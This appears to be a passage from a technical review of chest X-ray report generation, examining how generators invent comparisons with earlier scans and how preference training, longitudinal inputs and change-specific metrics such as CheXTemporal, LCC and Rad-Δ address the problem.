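A generator trained on edited reports learns not to compare scans, although radiologists are supposed to. Even a perfect edit removes information that doctors need. One of the 103 reports describes a "persistent large right perihilar mass" that is "slightly larger" than before. The human-edited version accurately describes a large mass but omits its growth, which is one of the main reasons to suspect cancer. GILBERT likewise removed "new" from "New nodular opacities within both upper lobes", which the radiologist thought were metastases.

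A generator with a single image can't know that the mass has grown or that the nodules are new. Leaving the comparison out makes the draft incomplete, but a radiologist can add a missing comparison more safely than they can spot a plausible guess that is wrong. This argument seems right for a patient's first scan, or when the earlier images are unavailable. It's less convincing when the patient has a prior exam, as most patients in MIMIC-CXR do. The radiologist then has to make the comparison, which means looking at both scans anyway, and much of the time saved may disappear.

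Some recent generators are still trained on ordinary reports without access to earlier scans. *ICGF-CXRMate* (2026) gives its generator the current images and emergency department records, such as the patient's medicines and clinical history. It leaves out prior exams because the best-performing combination of these inputs in an earlier study excluded them. The generator is trained to produce the findings and impressions that radiologists wrote. Unless references to earlier scans are deleted from those sections first, it has to learn sentences about change without seeing what changed. Deleting the references makes the text fit the current images, but also removes what the radiologist learned from the earlier ones.

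## Why did preference training cut invented comparisons when fine-tuning on edited reports did not?

Fine-tuning probably failed because the edited reports still contained many comparisons. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 remove references to earlier scans from 19,806 reports. The edited reports still averaged 1.17 lines with a comparison word, and a generator fine-tuned on them averaged 1.28 in the reports it wrote. Preference training paired each edited report with its original and taught the generator to favor the edited one, which reduced the average to between 0.28 and 0.42. The researchers concluded that the preference method itself was necessary, but ordinary training also seems to work if few enough comparisons remain in the training reports.

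### How GPT-4 edited the reports

The researchers, from the group that did the 2022 deletion study, started with a generator they had already trained on unedited MIMIC-CXR reports. Its prompt contained the image and, where available, the reason for the examination and the report's "Comparison" section. The prompt therefore often indicated that an earlier scan existed, but it never included that scan.

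They then picked 20,000 training reports containing the letters "compar" and had GPT-4 label each line by how much it depended on a prior exam. (They later discarded a few reports with unusable output or no text left.)

| Dependence on a prior exam | Treatment | Example | Training lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keep | "Heart is enlarged" | 58,178 |
| Partial | Rewrite | "Consolidation has worsened" becomes "Consolidation is present" | 37,591 |
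| All | Drop | "Heart size is stable" | 11,468 |

GPT-4's rule for "stable" is better than the one given to the experts in 2022, who had to replace "heart size is stable" with a guess about the heart. GPT-4 was told to delete such a line unless the rest of it described the current state. In "The cardiomediastinal silhouettes are stable reflective of a tortuous thoracic aorta", the rule removes only "stable", because the twisted aorta is visible in the current image.

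The rule for "worsened" is also sound, since a finding that has worsened is still there. But another example in the prompt turns "heart has enlarged" into "Heart is enlarged", which doesn't follow, because a heart can grow and still be of normal size.

Following the general instruction would give the right edit for "resolved". GPT-4 was told to drop a line only if it gave no clear information about the current exam, such as whether an abnormality was present or absent. "The effusion has resolved" means there is no effusion now, so it should become "No effusion". None of the printed examples shows whether GPT-4 made that edit.

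To count the remaining comparisons, the researchers searched each line for 43 word fragments. These include "resol" and "cleared", which the 2022 list lacked, so "the effusion has resolved" counts as a comparison. They also include "lower", which wrongly matches "left lower lobe". In 165 generated reports, radiologists counted an average of 0.63 lines with comparisons per report, while the automatic search counted 0.76, so the search overcounts by about a fifth.

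By this measure, GPT-4 reduced the number of lines with comparisons by only 60%, from 58,512 to 23,169. Of those that remained, GPT-4 had labelled 10,583 as independent of any prior exam and rewritten the other 12,586. In one case it changed "perhaps increased opacity" to "Findings show increased opacity", which keeps the comparison but removes the uncertainty. The researchers released the edited text as *ReXPref-Prior* (2024), with a warning that GPT-4 occasionally introduced unrealistic wording or deleted extra information.

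### How preference training works

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate one text for each image. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two, one preferred and one rejected. Here the edited report was preferred and the radiologist's original was rejected.

DPO also keeps a frozen copy of the generator as it was before this training. For an image x and a report y, the two versions give

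change(y) = log p(y | x) − log p_frozen(y | x)

A positive value means that training has made the report more likely. The loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [change(edited) − change(original)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and β is a constant that the researchers set to 0.1. Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. It falls as the edited report becomes more likely relative to the original.

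The researchers worried that this would also penalize accurate lines in the rejected report, so they tried a weighted version. It multiplies the log-probability of every line the two reports share by a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. Setting γ = 1 gives the standard loss, and γ = 0 ignores the shared lines.

Suppose the original report is "Consolidation has worsened. No pneumothorax." and the edited one is "Consolidation is present. No pneumothorax." After some training, the changes might be:

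| Line | Edited report | Original report |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| No pneumothorax | +0.2 | −0.4 |

The pneumothorax line has two different values because its probability depends on the text before it. The consolidation lines contribute 3.0 to the gap between the reports, and the pneumothorax lines contribute 0.6, multiplied by γ:

| γ | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.53 |
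| 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.55 |

If the pneumothorax line came first, the text before it would be the same in both reports. Its two changes would then be equal and cancel out, and γ would make no difference. So even the standard loss does not penalize accurate lines before the first edit, and the researchers' worry applies only to shared lines after it.

### Results on 1,383 test studies

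The researchers scored every model twice, once against the original reference reports and once against versions that GPT-4 had edited. In each pair of scores below, the score against the original references comes first. Higher is better for RadGraph F1, and lower is better for RadCliQ.

| Further training | Lines with a comparison, per report | Reports with a comparison | RadGraph F1 | RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
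| None | 1.34 | 51.6% | 0.200 / 0.192 | 1.39 / 1.38 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.28 | 56.0% | 0.260 / 0.252 | 1.01 / 1.00 |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 27.4% | 0.194 / 0.193 | 1.34 / 1.28 |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 20.9% | 0.175 / 0.176 | 1.42 / 1.36 |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 25.2% | 0.197 / 0.195 | 1.36 / 1.32 |

Preference training cut the number of lines with comparisons by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. Fine-tuning made no significant difference to that number, and the share of reports with at least one comparison went up slightly.

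The result for γ = 0.5 is odd because a setting halfway between the other two should give a result between theirs, but it has the fewest comparisons and the worst RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ of the three. Chance differences between training runs could explain this. The researchers saved each model every 2,000 steps and tested the version with the best combined ranking on RadCliQ and comparisons, so the γ = 0.5 model may have gone further in trading accuracy for fewer comparisons. The published confidence intervals would not reveal this kind of variation, because they reflect only the choice of test reports.

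Fine-tuning scored best by a wide margin on both clinical metrics, RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ, even against the edited references. Anyone choosing a generator by either metric would therefore pick the one that makes comparisons in 56% of its reports. The edited references are a weak check, because they still average 1.24 lines with a comparison word.

But leftover comparisons can't explain the whole lead, because the generator with no further training wrote about as many and scored far lower. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that reports mentioning earlier exams describe harder cases, so training on them improves accuracy. Some of the gain may also come from closer imitation of the radiologists' wording, since BLEU-1 against the edited references rose from 0.25 to 0.33. DPO trains this imitation less, because much of the text shared by the two reports in each pair cancels out of its loss.

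### What the expert review can show

For each of 33 studies, a radiologist or radiology resident also read five reports, one from each model, in random order and without knowing which model had written which. A major error was a difference from the original radiologist's report that would probably affect the patient's care. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Further training | Lines with a comparison, per report | Reports with a comparison | Reports with a major error |
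|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 11 (33%) | 21 (64%) |
| Fine-tuning | 0.97 | 15 (45%) | 20 (61%) |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.52 | 8 (24%) | 21 (64%) |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.30 | 6 (18%) | 28 (85%) |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 6 (18%) | 23 (70%) |

The reviewers' counts support the automatic ones, although the reductions are smaller. Fine-tuning had a large lead on the clinical metrics, but the reviewers found major errors in only one fewer of its reports.

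The jump to 85% is a warning sign, but it reflects a net difference of seven reports. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 47% to 78% before training and 69% to 93% at γ = 0.5. A paired test would be better, because both models described the same patients. If seven reports became worse and none became better, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. If ten became worse and three became better, it would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The published results don't include the number of reports that changed in each direction.

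The sample is also too small to show that the other two settings are safe. The rate of major errors was the same before and after training with γ = 1, but with 33 studies a true rise or fall of 20 percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The original generator made a major error in nearly two thirds of its reports, so removing the comparisons would not have made it ready for clinical use.

### Was the preference loss necessary?

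Banerjee and colleagues argue that "data quality alone cannot reduce hallucinated prior exams", because the fine-tuned model learned from the same edited reports. Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *CheXalign* that fine-tuning on good answers can also make bad answers more likely. The edited and original reports share most of their words, so a model that learns to write one also gets better at writing the other. DPO should help because it trains the model to make the edited report more likely relative to the original.

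But the experiment doesn't test fine-tuning on clean data, because GPT-4 left so many comparisons in the edited reports. A model that imitated those reports perfectly would write about 1.17 lines with comparisons per report. The fine-tuned model wrote 1.28, so it nearly matched the data it was trained on.

The same leftovers do much less harm in DPO, which seems to me the best explanation of the result. If GPT-4 missed a comparison, the line appears in both reports in the pair, so its effect largely cancels out. The model learns from the comparisons that GPT-4 did remove and can generalize to phrases that it missed.

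The learning rate is a weaker explanation. It peaked at 0.0000005 for every method, which is normal for DPO, but fine-tuning that updates a small set of added weights, as here, usually uses a rate hundreds of times higher. However, the fine-tuned model's scores changed a great deal, so it did learn. A higher rate might have brought it closer to 1.17, but the remaining gap was small.

The researchers chose only training reports that contained "compar", which probably left more comparison words in the text after editing. After editing, 24% of the lines in the training reports still contained a comparison word, compared with 13% in the validation reports, which the researchers had not selected this way. Fine-tuning on a random sample might therefore have worked somewhat better.

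DPO may have cut invented comparisons partly by making reports shorter. GPT-4 removed more than one line for every two reports, so the preferred report was often the shorter one. A model that learns to write less will also write fewer comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues do not give the length of the generated reports, so it isn't clear how much this contributed.

The strongest evidence against necessity comes from Wang and colleagues, whose LLM-RG4 generator had unsupported content in only 1.5% of its reports without any preference training. Their editing was much more thorough. One model judged whether a report still contained anything its inputs could not support, and another, Llama 3, rewrote it, for up to three rounds. They also discarded a report if the editing changed CheXbert's labels for its impression, a safeguard that should catch some reversals of meaning. In the single-image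 training reports, comparisons remained in just 0.3%. When they retrained an older generator, CXRMate, on the same collection, its rate was 1.0%, which suggests that the text mattered more than the design of the model. (CXRMate's training did include reinforcement learning, but to improve clinical accuracy.)

These percentages are not comparable with Banerjee and colleagues' 56%, because the detectors differ. Wang and colleagues' detector was also trained on Llama 3's judgments, so it may miss the same comparisons that Llama 3 missed while editing. Still, the gap between LLM-RG4 and most of the other generators they tested is too large for these shared misses to explain fully.

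*RA-RRG* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Its generator works from key phrases extracted from reports. Also without preference training, it used the word "prior" in 1.0% of its reports, compared with 7.7% and 24.3% for two generators whose training text referred to earlier scans.

A direct test would train the same generator with each method separately, on poorly edited reports and on thoroughly edited ones. If DPO still cut invented comparisons far more than fine-tuning did when both used the thoroughly edited reports, the case that the loss explains the difference would be much stronger.

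### Preference and reinforcement training since 2024

Most later work has used preference training to correct findings rather than to remove comparisons. Whether it also affects invented comparisons depends on how the researchers build the preference pairs.

Hein and colleagues had a generator write four reports for each image, then used the ones with the highest and lowest GREEN scores as the preferred and rejected reports. GREEN compares each generated report with the radiologist's unedited report. A guess of "unchanged" that happened to match the radiologist's report could therefore help a generated report become the preferred one, and training would then encourage such guesses. Hein and colleagues also found that models trained this way tended to raise their GREEN scores by writing longer reports, so they introduced a version of the score that penalizes excess length.

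*Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the generator's own report as the rejected one. GPT-4o writes the preferred report, keeping the generator's style but correcting the findings, which an extraction tool has marked as present or absent. This focuses training on clinical errors. But if GPT-4o treats an invented "unchanged" as a matter of style, the word will appear in both reports and training will barely affect its use.

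In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) also edited the model's own text and applied the preference loss only to the words that differed, much like γ = 0. They added a separate penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, and without it the GREEN score for chest X-ray reports fell by 22 points. Banerjee and colleagues' γ = 0 model had no such penalty and did not collapse, perhaps because of its low learning rate. The approach would suit invented comparisons well, since an editor could remove them from the generator's own reports and leave everything else alone.

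Preference training also does not reliably improve reports in general. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested nine versions of preference training on two medical models. One of their measures was completeness, the percentage of statements in the reference report that the generated report also supports. LLaVA-Med's completeness was 15.8% before preference training and between 10.8% and 18.3% afterwards, and seven of the nine versions lowered it. No version changed HuatuoGPT-Vision's completeness by more than one percentage point.

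In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, using a general metric, RadGraph F1, as the reward improved only that score and led to very short reports. Such reports probably contain few comparisons, so a count of comparisons per report could improve while the reports got worse. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) takes a different approach and gives the generator the earlier image and report during training. It also groups its results by type of change, with a separate group for first studies, where any comparison with an earlier scan would be invented.

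Li and colleagues target invented comparisons without retraining the generator. They ran original and edited versions of reports through it and used the differences in its internal activity to find a direction that corresponds to writing about earlier scans. They then shifted its activity in the opposite direction during report generation. On BiomedGPT, the average probability that a classifier assigned to the presence of a reference to an earlier scan fell from 0.237 to 0.189, or about 20%. F1 for the findings rose from 0.224 to 0.321. The method was less effective on LLaVA-Med, which processes images differently.

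The reduction looks small compared with DPO's, though the measures differ. The method's main advantage is that a hospital could switch it off when an earlier scan is available. DPO changes the generator's weights, and in Banerjee and colleagues' training pairs the preferred report was always the one edited to remove comparisons, so the generator had no examples of when a comparison is appropriate.

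## Does giving the generator the earlier scan make its statements of change true?

Giving the generator the earlier scan does not reliably make its statements of change true. It provides a basis for comparison, but models are still poor at detecting change between two X-rays. In *CheXTemporal*, radiologists assigned 1,787 labels of change from the images alone. The best model averaged an F1 of 0.394 over the five classes and did worst on "resolved". Radiologists also disagree about whether anything has changed, which limits how well anyone can check such a statement.

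### How a model takes in a prior exam

Comparisons refer to an earlier exam, so the alternative to deleting them is to give the generator the earlier image, the earlier report or both. Zhou and colleagues found generators of all three kinds. With the earlier image, a model can in principle compare the two images itself. The earlier report gives the old findings in words, which are easier to use but also easy to copy. Most longitudinal generators that take a single prior exam use the latest one, because older ones can mislead the model. A system called HERGen, however, uses up to five.

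Bannur, Hyland and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Exploit Temporal Structure for Biomedical Vision-Language Processing*, introduced BioViL-T, an encoder (the part of a model that turns an image into numbers) that several later systems build on. It works in four steps:

1. A network divides each X-ray into a 14 × 14 grid and describes each square with a list of numbers.
2. The encoder adds numbers for the square's position and for whether it comes from the earlier or the current image.
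3. Attention layers let each square of the current image draw on every square of both images. This produces a second description of the current image, which can include how it differs from the earlier one.
4. The encoder places this second description beside the description of the current image alone.

If there is no earlier image, a learned placeholder replaces the second description, so the model has an explicit sign that there is nothing to compare.

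The third step also deals with posture, which differs between scans. A simpler method is to shift, rotate and scale one image to match the other, but an X-ray flattens a three-dimensional chest, so these adjustments can't line everything up. This alignment raised an older encoder's accuracy on changes in pleural effusion only from 62.3% to 63.0%, while BioViL-T reached 67.0%.

*MAIRA-2*, from an overlapping team at Microsoft, leaves the comparison to the language model. Its encoder turns each image into 1,369 pieces. The prompt contains the pieces of the current front view, the side view and the earlier front view, followed by the earlier report and sections of the current report, including "Comparison". When a patient has no prior exam, the prompt omits the earlier view and report.

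Other designs try to direct the comparison. CCXRG, one of the systems in Zhou and colleagues' survey, detects anatomical regions in both images and uses only those, which should help it compare corresponding regions. In *CPVB-RG*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) contrast attention to differences with attention to anatomy that both images share, so that the unchanged ribs and spine don't obscure a new opacity. They report better scores on language and clinical metrics, as papers on new longitudinal generators, such as *TIM* (2026), usually do. But these standard metrics are weak tests of whether a statement of change is true.

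### What happens when the prior exam is missing

Withholding both the prior exam and the "Comparison" section cut the share of MAIRA-2's reports with a comparison by more than half. The researchers also withheld each separately, which is more informative:

| Missing input | Missing during | Reports with a comparison | ROUGE-L | Sentences the reference supports | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
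| None | – | 85.6% | 38.4 | 52.6% | 43.7 |
| Prior exam | Testing | 72.9% | 37.9 | 51.5% | 39.2 |
| Prior exam | Training and testing | 82.8% | 38.2 | 52.5% | 40.0 |
| "Comparison" section | Testing | 71.2% | 29.8 | 47.9% | 39.9 |
| "Comparison" section | Training and testing | 86.4% | 34.9 | 52.7% | 41.9 |

The second row covers a situation that could easily happen in a hospital, where the "Comparison" section lists an earlier scan but the scan itself fails to load. The generator still writes comparisons in nearly three quarters of its reports, and all of them are guesses.

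The researchers suggest that the "Comparison" section indicates whether the model should mention change, and that the earlier image makes its descriptions of change correct. The table supports the first claim, since a version that received the "Comparison" section but never a prior exam wrote almost as many comparisons as the full model.

The second half is doubtful. The fifth column gives the share of generated sentences that follow from the radiologist's report, and a sentence that states the wrong change should fail that test. Yet supplying the prior exam raised the share only from 52.5% to 52.6%. CheXbert F1 did rise, so the prior exam helped the model name the right diseases. But the researchers always removed the earlier image and report together, and the model could have copied those diseases from the earlier report. They acknowledge that it may rely on such shortcuts instead of fully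 using the images.

Wang and colleagues trained their generator, LLM-RG4, on four combinations of inputs, with or without a side view and with or without the earlier report. It never receives the earlier image. They rewrote each training report to match its inputs, so comparisons remained only where the model had an earlier report. Unsupported content then appeared in no more than 2.1% of its reports under any combination. This is good evidence that a single generator can learn when to compare, but not that its comparisons are true, because when the model has an earlier report, the measure counts comparisons as supported whether or not they are correct.

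In one of their examples, the radiologist had found "some decrease in the opacification at the right base" in a patient with chest tubes. Given the earlier report, LLM-RG4 wrote that there was little overall change in the tubes and did not mention the decrease. It described the air under the patient's skin as "slightly less" when it had only the front view, but as "again seen" when it also had the side view. Without the earlier report, it made no explicit comparisons, but with either set of views it used the word "residual", which implies that there used to be more fluid or collapse. The tubes may justify that guess, since doctors insert them to drain fluid or air.

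BioViL-T provides better evidence that the earlier image itself helps. Bannur and colleagues scored generated reports on how well their words describing change matched the radiologist's. The score was 13.7 with neither the earlier image nor the earlier report, 16.0 with the image alone, 16.3 with the report alone and 17.5 with both. So the image adds a little information that the report doesn't contain.

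They also hid single words in real reports and had the model predict them with and without the earlier image. The image consistently helped only with words of change, especially "persist", "improving", "remains", "unchanged" and "residual". Part of this benefit may come from the mere presence of an earlier image, which makes "unchanged" more likely whatever the image shows. Substituting another patient's scan would test how much of the benefit depends on the image's content.

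### Can models detect change between two images?

Models can judge change between two scans to some extent. After training on labelled pairs, BioViL-T chose correctly between improving, stable and worsening 67.0% of the time for effusion and 68.5% for pulmonary edema, averaged over the three classes. Guessing would give 33.3%. For pneumothorax, which may appear only as a faint line, its accuracy was 42.6%.

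But a model can receive both images and not use the difference between them. Aranya and Desai (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a model to write sentences such as "Interval worsening of pneumothorax" and give the coordinates of a box around the affected region. It chose the right class for 48.0% of 22,553 test cases. Always answering "stable" would have scored 43.8%, and the model did that when they trained it without the boxes, even though it still had both images. They call the ability to detect change "emergent" because it arises only when a model learns to compare and locate at the same time, but a gain of 4.2 percentage points is weak evidence for that. The full model recognised only 26.3% of improvements. It was right about the heart 68.8% of the time but about the lungs only 45%, probably because the heart has a clear edge.

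Reversing the order of the images tests whether a model is comparing them or just assuming a typical course of illness. A recovery viewed backwards looks like a deterioration, so the right answer changes too. In *CheXthought*, MedGemma 1.5 described the course correctly for 59% of series in the right order but only 24% in reverse. The model that *CheXthought* introduces fell only from 95% to 87%, so training can largely fix this weakness. *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays* (2026) uses reversed pairs in training.

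"Stable" is hard to judge because two X-rays of an unchanged patient never look identical. *TemMed-Bench* (2025) includes a pair in which opacities at the base of both lungs had not changed, but most of the models tested answered that they had. The images differed in exposure, rotation and how deeply the patient had breathed in, which can all change how bright the lung bases look. Tubes and wires had also changed, which may have misled the models.

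Models also did poorly on other tasks. Their accuracy was consistently low on *MI-CXR* (2026), a multiple-choice test on series of X-rays. In *CT-ΔBench* (2026), models that had not been trained on the task described the differences between two CT scans, and their F1 for correctly reported changes was between 0 and 0.0175.

Large changes are easier to describe correctly. In one example from the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the developer's model and GPT-5.4 both correctly described a worsening opacity and a growing effusion, while Claude Opus 4.7 missed the effusion and reported two catheters that were not there. The developer acknowledges that subtler changes are harder to detect in a single pass. Its commercial system therefore reads each scan separately and then compares the two readings. This should make the system less likely to copy old findings, but a small error in either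 reading could then look like a change.

### CheXTemporal

Many of these tests take their answers from radiologists' reports, so a model can score well by learning how radiologists write. Prakash and colleagues avoided this with *CheXTemporal*. Seven physicians with radiology training compared pairs of X-rays from 197 patients without seeing the reports. They sorted changes in 11 findings into the five classes. For every finding except edema, which is too diffuse to outline, they also drew boxes around the affected regions and labelled each region separately. Of the 1,497 combinations of an image pair and a finding, 258 had more than one label, because the disease had changed differently in different places. A sentence such as "the opacities have improved" can't be entirely right in those cases.

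The researchers first tested five existing models without further training. Each model compared its representation of the two images with 37 phrases, such as "pleural effusion is worsening", and chose the class with the closest match. BioViL-T did best, with a macro F1 of 0.249. This is the plain average of the F1 scores for the five classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The phrase list wrongly puts "resolving" under "resolved" instead of "improved", which may have lowered the models' scores slightly.

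A language model compared pairs of reports to label another 282,214 examples, of which 246,454 went into the training set. The researchers used this set to train a simple classifier and a more elaborate model, Prog-JEPA. Prog-JEPA receives BioViL-T's description of the two images and a question such as "What is the progression of pleural effusion?" It predicts a list of numbers that represents the answer, then picks the class whose sentence is represented by the most similar list.

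| Class | Training examples | Test examples | BioViL-T, no further training | Simple classifier | Prog-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 128,123 | 509 | 0.145 | 0.515 | 0.612 |
| Worse | 56,842 | 286 | 0.417 | 0.488 | 0.436 |
| Improved | 32,221 | 275 | 0.297 | 0.463 | 0.370 |
| New | 26,597 | 97 | 0.212 | 0.272 | 0.308 |
| Resolved | 2,671 | 72 | 0.175 | 0.228 | 0.244 |
| **All (macro F1)** | 246,454 | 1,239 | 0.249 | 0.393 | 0.394 |

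Training helps, and most of the gain is on "stable". Without training, BioViL-T chose "stable" for only 111 cases, although that was correct for 509. The simple classifier did as well as Prog-JEPA on macro F1, so on this test the labels mattered more than the design. Prog-JEPA was better on two outside test sets (0.512 against 0.420, and 0.586 against 0.509), but neither set includes "new" or "resolved".

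Accuracy is still low. Prog-JEPA was right in 48.1% of the cases that had a single label, while always answering "stable" would have been right in 41.1%. The study did not test large general-purpose models, which may do better.

"Resolved" has the lowest F1 of the five classes for both trained models. A variant in the appendix reached 0.263, and calling every finding resolved would score 0.110. One reason is that only 1.1% of the training set is "resolved". New findings outnumber resolved ones by ten to one in the training set, but by 97 to 72 in the test set, where the labels come from images. Radiologists may often stop mentioning a disease once it has gone, which would leave a program that compares reports with nothing to label. How the researchers selected cases could also explain some of the difference.

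### Why a resolved finding is hard to locate

When an effusion grows, the extra fluid is visible on the current image, where a model can locate it. Once an effusion has resolved, the area looks like normal lung, and only the earlier image shows where the fluid was. The model then has to find the fluid on the earlier image, match its location on the current one despite differences in posture, and recognise that nothing abnormal remains.

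Prakash and colleagues tested this by producing a heat map of the current image for each statement of change. They measured how often a point inside the radiologists' boxes was hotter than a point outside them, where 0.5 is chance. Prog-JEPA scored 0.672 for worsening findings and close to 0.5 for new, stable and improved ones. It scored 0.325 for resolved findings, which means the map tended to highlight places outside the boxes.

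This result is hard to interpret because radiologists had instructions to mark a resolved region only on the earlier image, yet the 52 "resolved" cases in this test have boxes on the current one. Some of these boxes may surround other patches of the same disease that had not cleared, and a heat map of what has resolved should not highlight them. Comparing the heat map with the box on the earlier image would be a fairer test.

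### How often radiologists agree

A second radiologist relabelled some of the cases without seeing the first set of labels. In 305 of them, each radiologist had given a single label. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages:

| Two radiologists' labels | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | 167 | 54.8% |
| One "stable", the other a change | about 108 | 35% |
| Different classes, same direction (such as "improved" and "resolved") | about 19 | 6% |
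| Opposite directions | 11 | 3.6% |

Some of this agreement would happen by chance, because "stable" is so common. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The radiologists' 54.8% agreement and the published kappa of 0.339 imply that about 32% agreement would be expected by chance, so the radiologists achieved roughly a third of the possible improvement over chance. Prog-JEPA's 48.1% looks less poor beside the radiologists' figure, although the two percentages come from different sets of cases.

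About 78% of the disagreements were between "stable" and some kind of change. The radiologists often disagreed about whether a small difference counted as a change, but rarely about the direction of a change. They agreed more about deterioration, with a kappa of 0.544 for separating new or worse findings from the rest. In 2023, Bannur and colleagues had similarly noticed that BioViL-T's errors tended to occur in cases where radiologists disagreed.

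Agreement may be better in practice, because a radiologist writing a report usually knows why the patient is in hospital and can look at more than two images. But the radiologist can also read the previous report, and may repeat its description when the images are ambiguous. Neither effect has been measured here.

One report's "unchanged" is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. If a generator writes "slightly smaller" where the radiologist wrote "unchanged", a second radiologist might well agree with the generator. Counting this as an error penalises the generator for having a different threshold for reporting change, and training on the report teaches it to use that radiologist's threshold. Writing "improved" where the radiologist wrote "worse" is much more likely to be a mistake.

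Many of these disagreements don't affect the current state, but one between "improved" and "resolved" does.

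## Can statements of change be scored and rewarded directly?

Researchers can score statements of change directly, and the best of these scores catch errors that general metrics miss. There is less evidence that rewarding such statements in training helps. In *STRIVE*, most of the improvement comes from a separate component that judges change, and the reward adds very little. The scores all test whether two reports describe the same change, so they may not reflect whether a report is right about today's scan.

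### Matching change words

The simplest scores compare only the words that express change. Bannur and colleagues introduced one of these, temporal entity match, along with BioViL-T. Temporal F1 is a later version of the same idea. Both collect the change words from each report and compute

F1 = 2 × shared change words / (change words in candidate + change words in reference)

Neither connects a word to the finding it describes. Suppose the right effusion has increased and the left one has decreased, and a generator reports the reverse. Both statements are wrong, but the score is a perfect 1 because both words match. Zhou and colleagues give examples of this problem and of a related one in reports that refer to several earlier scans. A description of a finding that grew and then shrank can match a description of one that shrank and then grew, because both use the same words.

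Word matching also penalizes correct statements that are worded differently, such as "enlarged" where the radiologist wrote "increased". This probably explains why temporal F1 did worse than guessing when Patel and Liu tested whether it could tell wrong statements of change from harmless synonym swaps.

### Counting errors

Radiologists can instead read both reports and count the errors. Six of them did this for ReXVal, a public set of 200 pairs of reports, using six categories of error. Four categories cover findings that are false, missing, in the wrong location or given the wrong severity. The other two cover change, where the candidate report mentions a comparison that is not in the reference report or omits one that is.

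Neither of the last two clearly covers a reversal, such as "improved" in the reference and "worsened" in the candidate, because both reports contain a comparison. A grader could count this as one invented comparison and one omission, or as a single error in severity.

RadCliQ is designed to predict the radiologists' error counts from BLEU, BERTScore, a comparison of CheXbert's internal representations, and RadGraph F1, with weights fitted to the ReXVal counts. Those counts include errors of comparison, but none of the four inputs measures change. RadCliQ therefore has little basis for detecting when a report differs from the reference only in its direction of change.

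GREEN gives the counting to a language model, which uses the same six categories:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

This score can reflect a wrong comparison, but one error has a limited effect on the score of a long report. A report with nine matched findings and one error of change scores 9/10. Omitting a comparison lowers the score as much as overstating the size of an effusion.

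### Matching findings together with their changes

More recent scores pair each change with the finding it belongs to. LUNGUAGESCORE converts reports into structured lists of findings and their attributes, and checks whether a patient's successive reports are consistent. Change is one of several attributes, along with location and severity, so getting the others right could partly offset an error about change in the score.

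*STRIVE* introduced Longitudinal Change Concordance (LCC), which scores only statements of change. A language model lists every change stated in a report, recording each as a finding with one of five labels: new, increased, stable, decreased or resolved. For each change in the reference report, a fixed program then looks for a change in the generated report that concerns the same finding, and counts the reference change as omitted if there is none.

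LCC has two versions. Fine LCC requires the same label and averages the F1 scores for the five labels. Coarse LCC requires only the same direction, so it merges "new" with "increased" and "resolved" with "decreased", and averages the F1 scores for worsening, stable and improving. The paper reports no comparison of LCC with radiologists' judgments.

Patel and Liu built their metric, Rad-Δ, for brain MRI but also tested it on chest X-rays. It has four steps:

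1. RadGraph-XL, a larger successor to RadGraph, tags the words of each report. A second model gives each observation word a probability for each of six labels: new, worsened, improved, stable, resolved, or no statement of change.
2. The program groups connected words into findings. In "the enhancing right frontal lesion is larger", the words "enhancing", "lesion" and "larger" form one finding.
3. It pairs findings across the two reports according to how many words and body parts they share.
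4. Each pair scores between 0 and 1, depending on how similar the two sets of probabilities are. A change that appears in only one of the reports scores 0.

If p and q are the probabilities for the two findings in a pair, the score is

agreement = 1 − ½ × Σ |p − q|

Before this last step, the program adds the probabilities for "stable" and for no statement of change. Patel and Liu chose this because paraphrases often changed one label into the other. A report can therefore leave out "unchanged" without losing marks.

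The second model was trained on labels from a language model that followed the written rules described earlier. Under these rules, "has not resolved" counts as stable and "resolving" as improved. "No residual effusion" counts as resolved, and "small, previously moderate" as improved. When the findings and the impression conflict about a change, the label follows the impression. For chest X-rays, "removed" counts as resolved when it describes a tube or wire. A difference that the radiologist attributes to the patient's position or breathing gets no change label.

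### How well the scores detect errors

The table extends Patel and Liu's tests on altered reports to three more metrics and to brain MRI. As before, 0.5 is chance, and the second number in each cell is for an outside collection. Change-F1, a metric for chest CT reports, uses a language model to match findings and their changes.

| Test | Rad-Δ | GREEN | Change-F1 | Temporal F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
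| Chest X-ray, scripted errors against synonym swaps | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.40 / 0.43 |
| Chest X-ray, written errors against paraphrases | 0.83 / 0.65 | 0.49 / 0.43 | 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Brain MRI, scripted errors against synonym swaps | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.41 |
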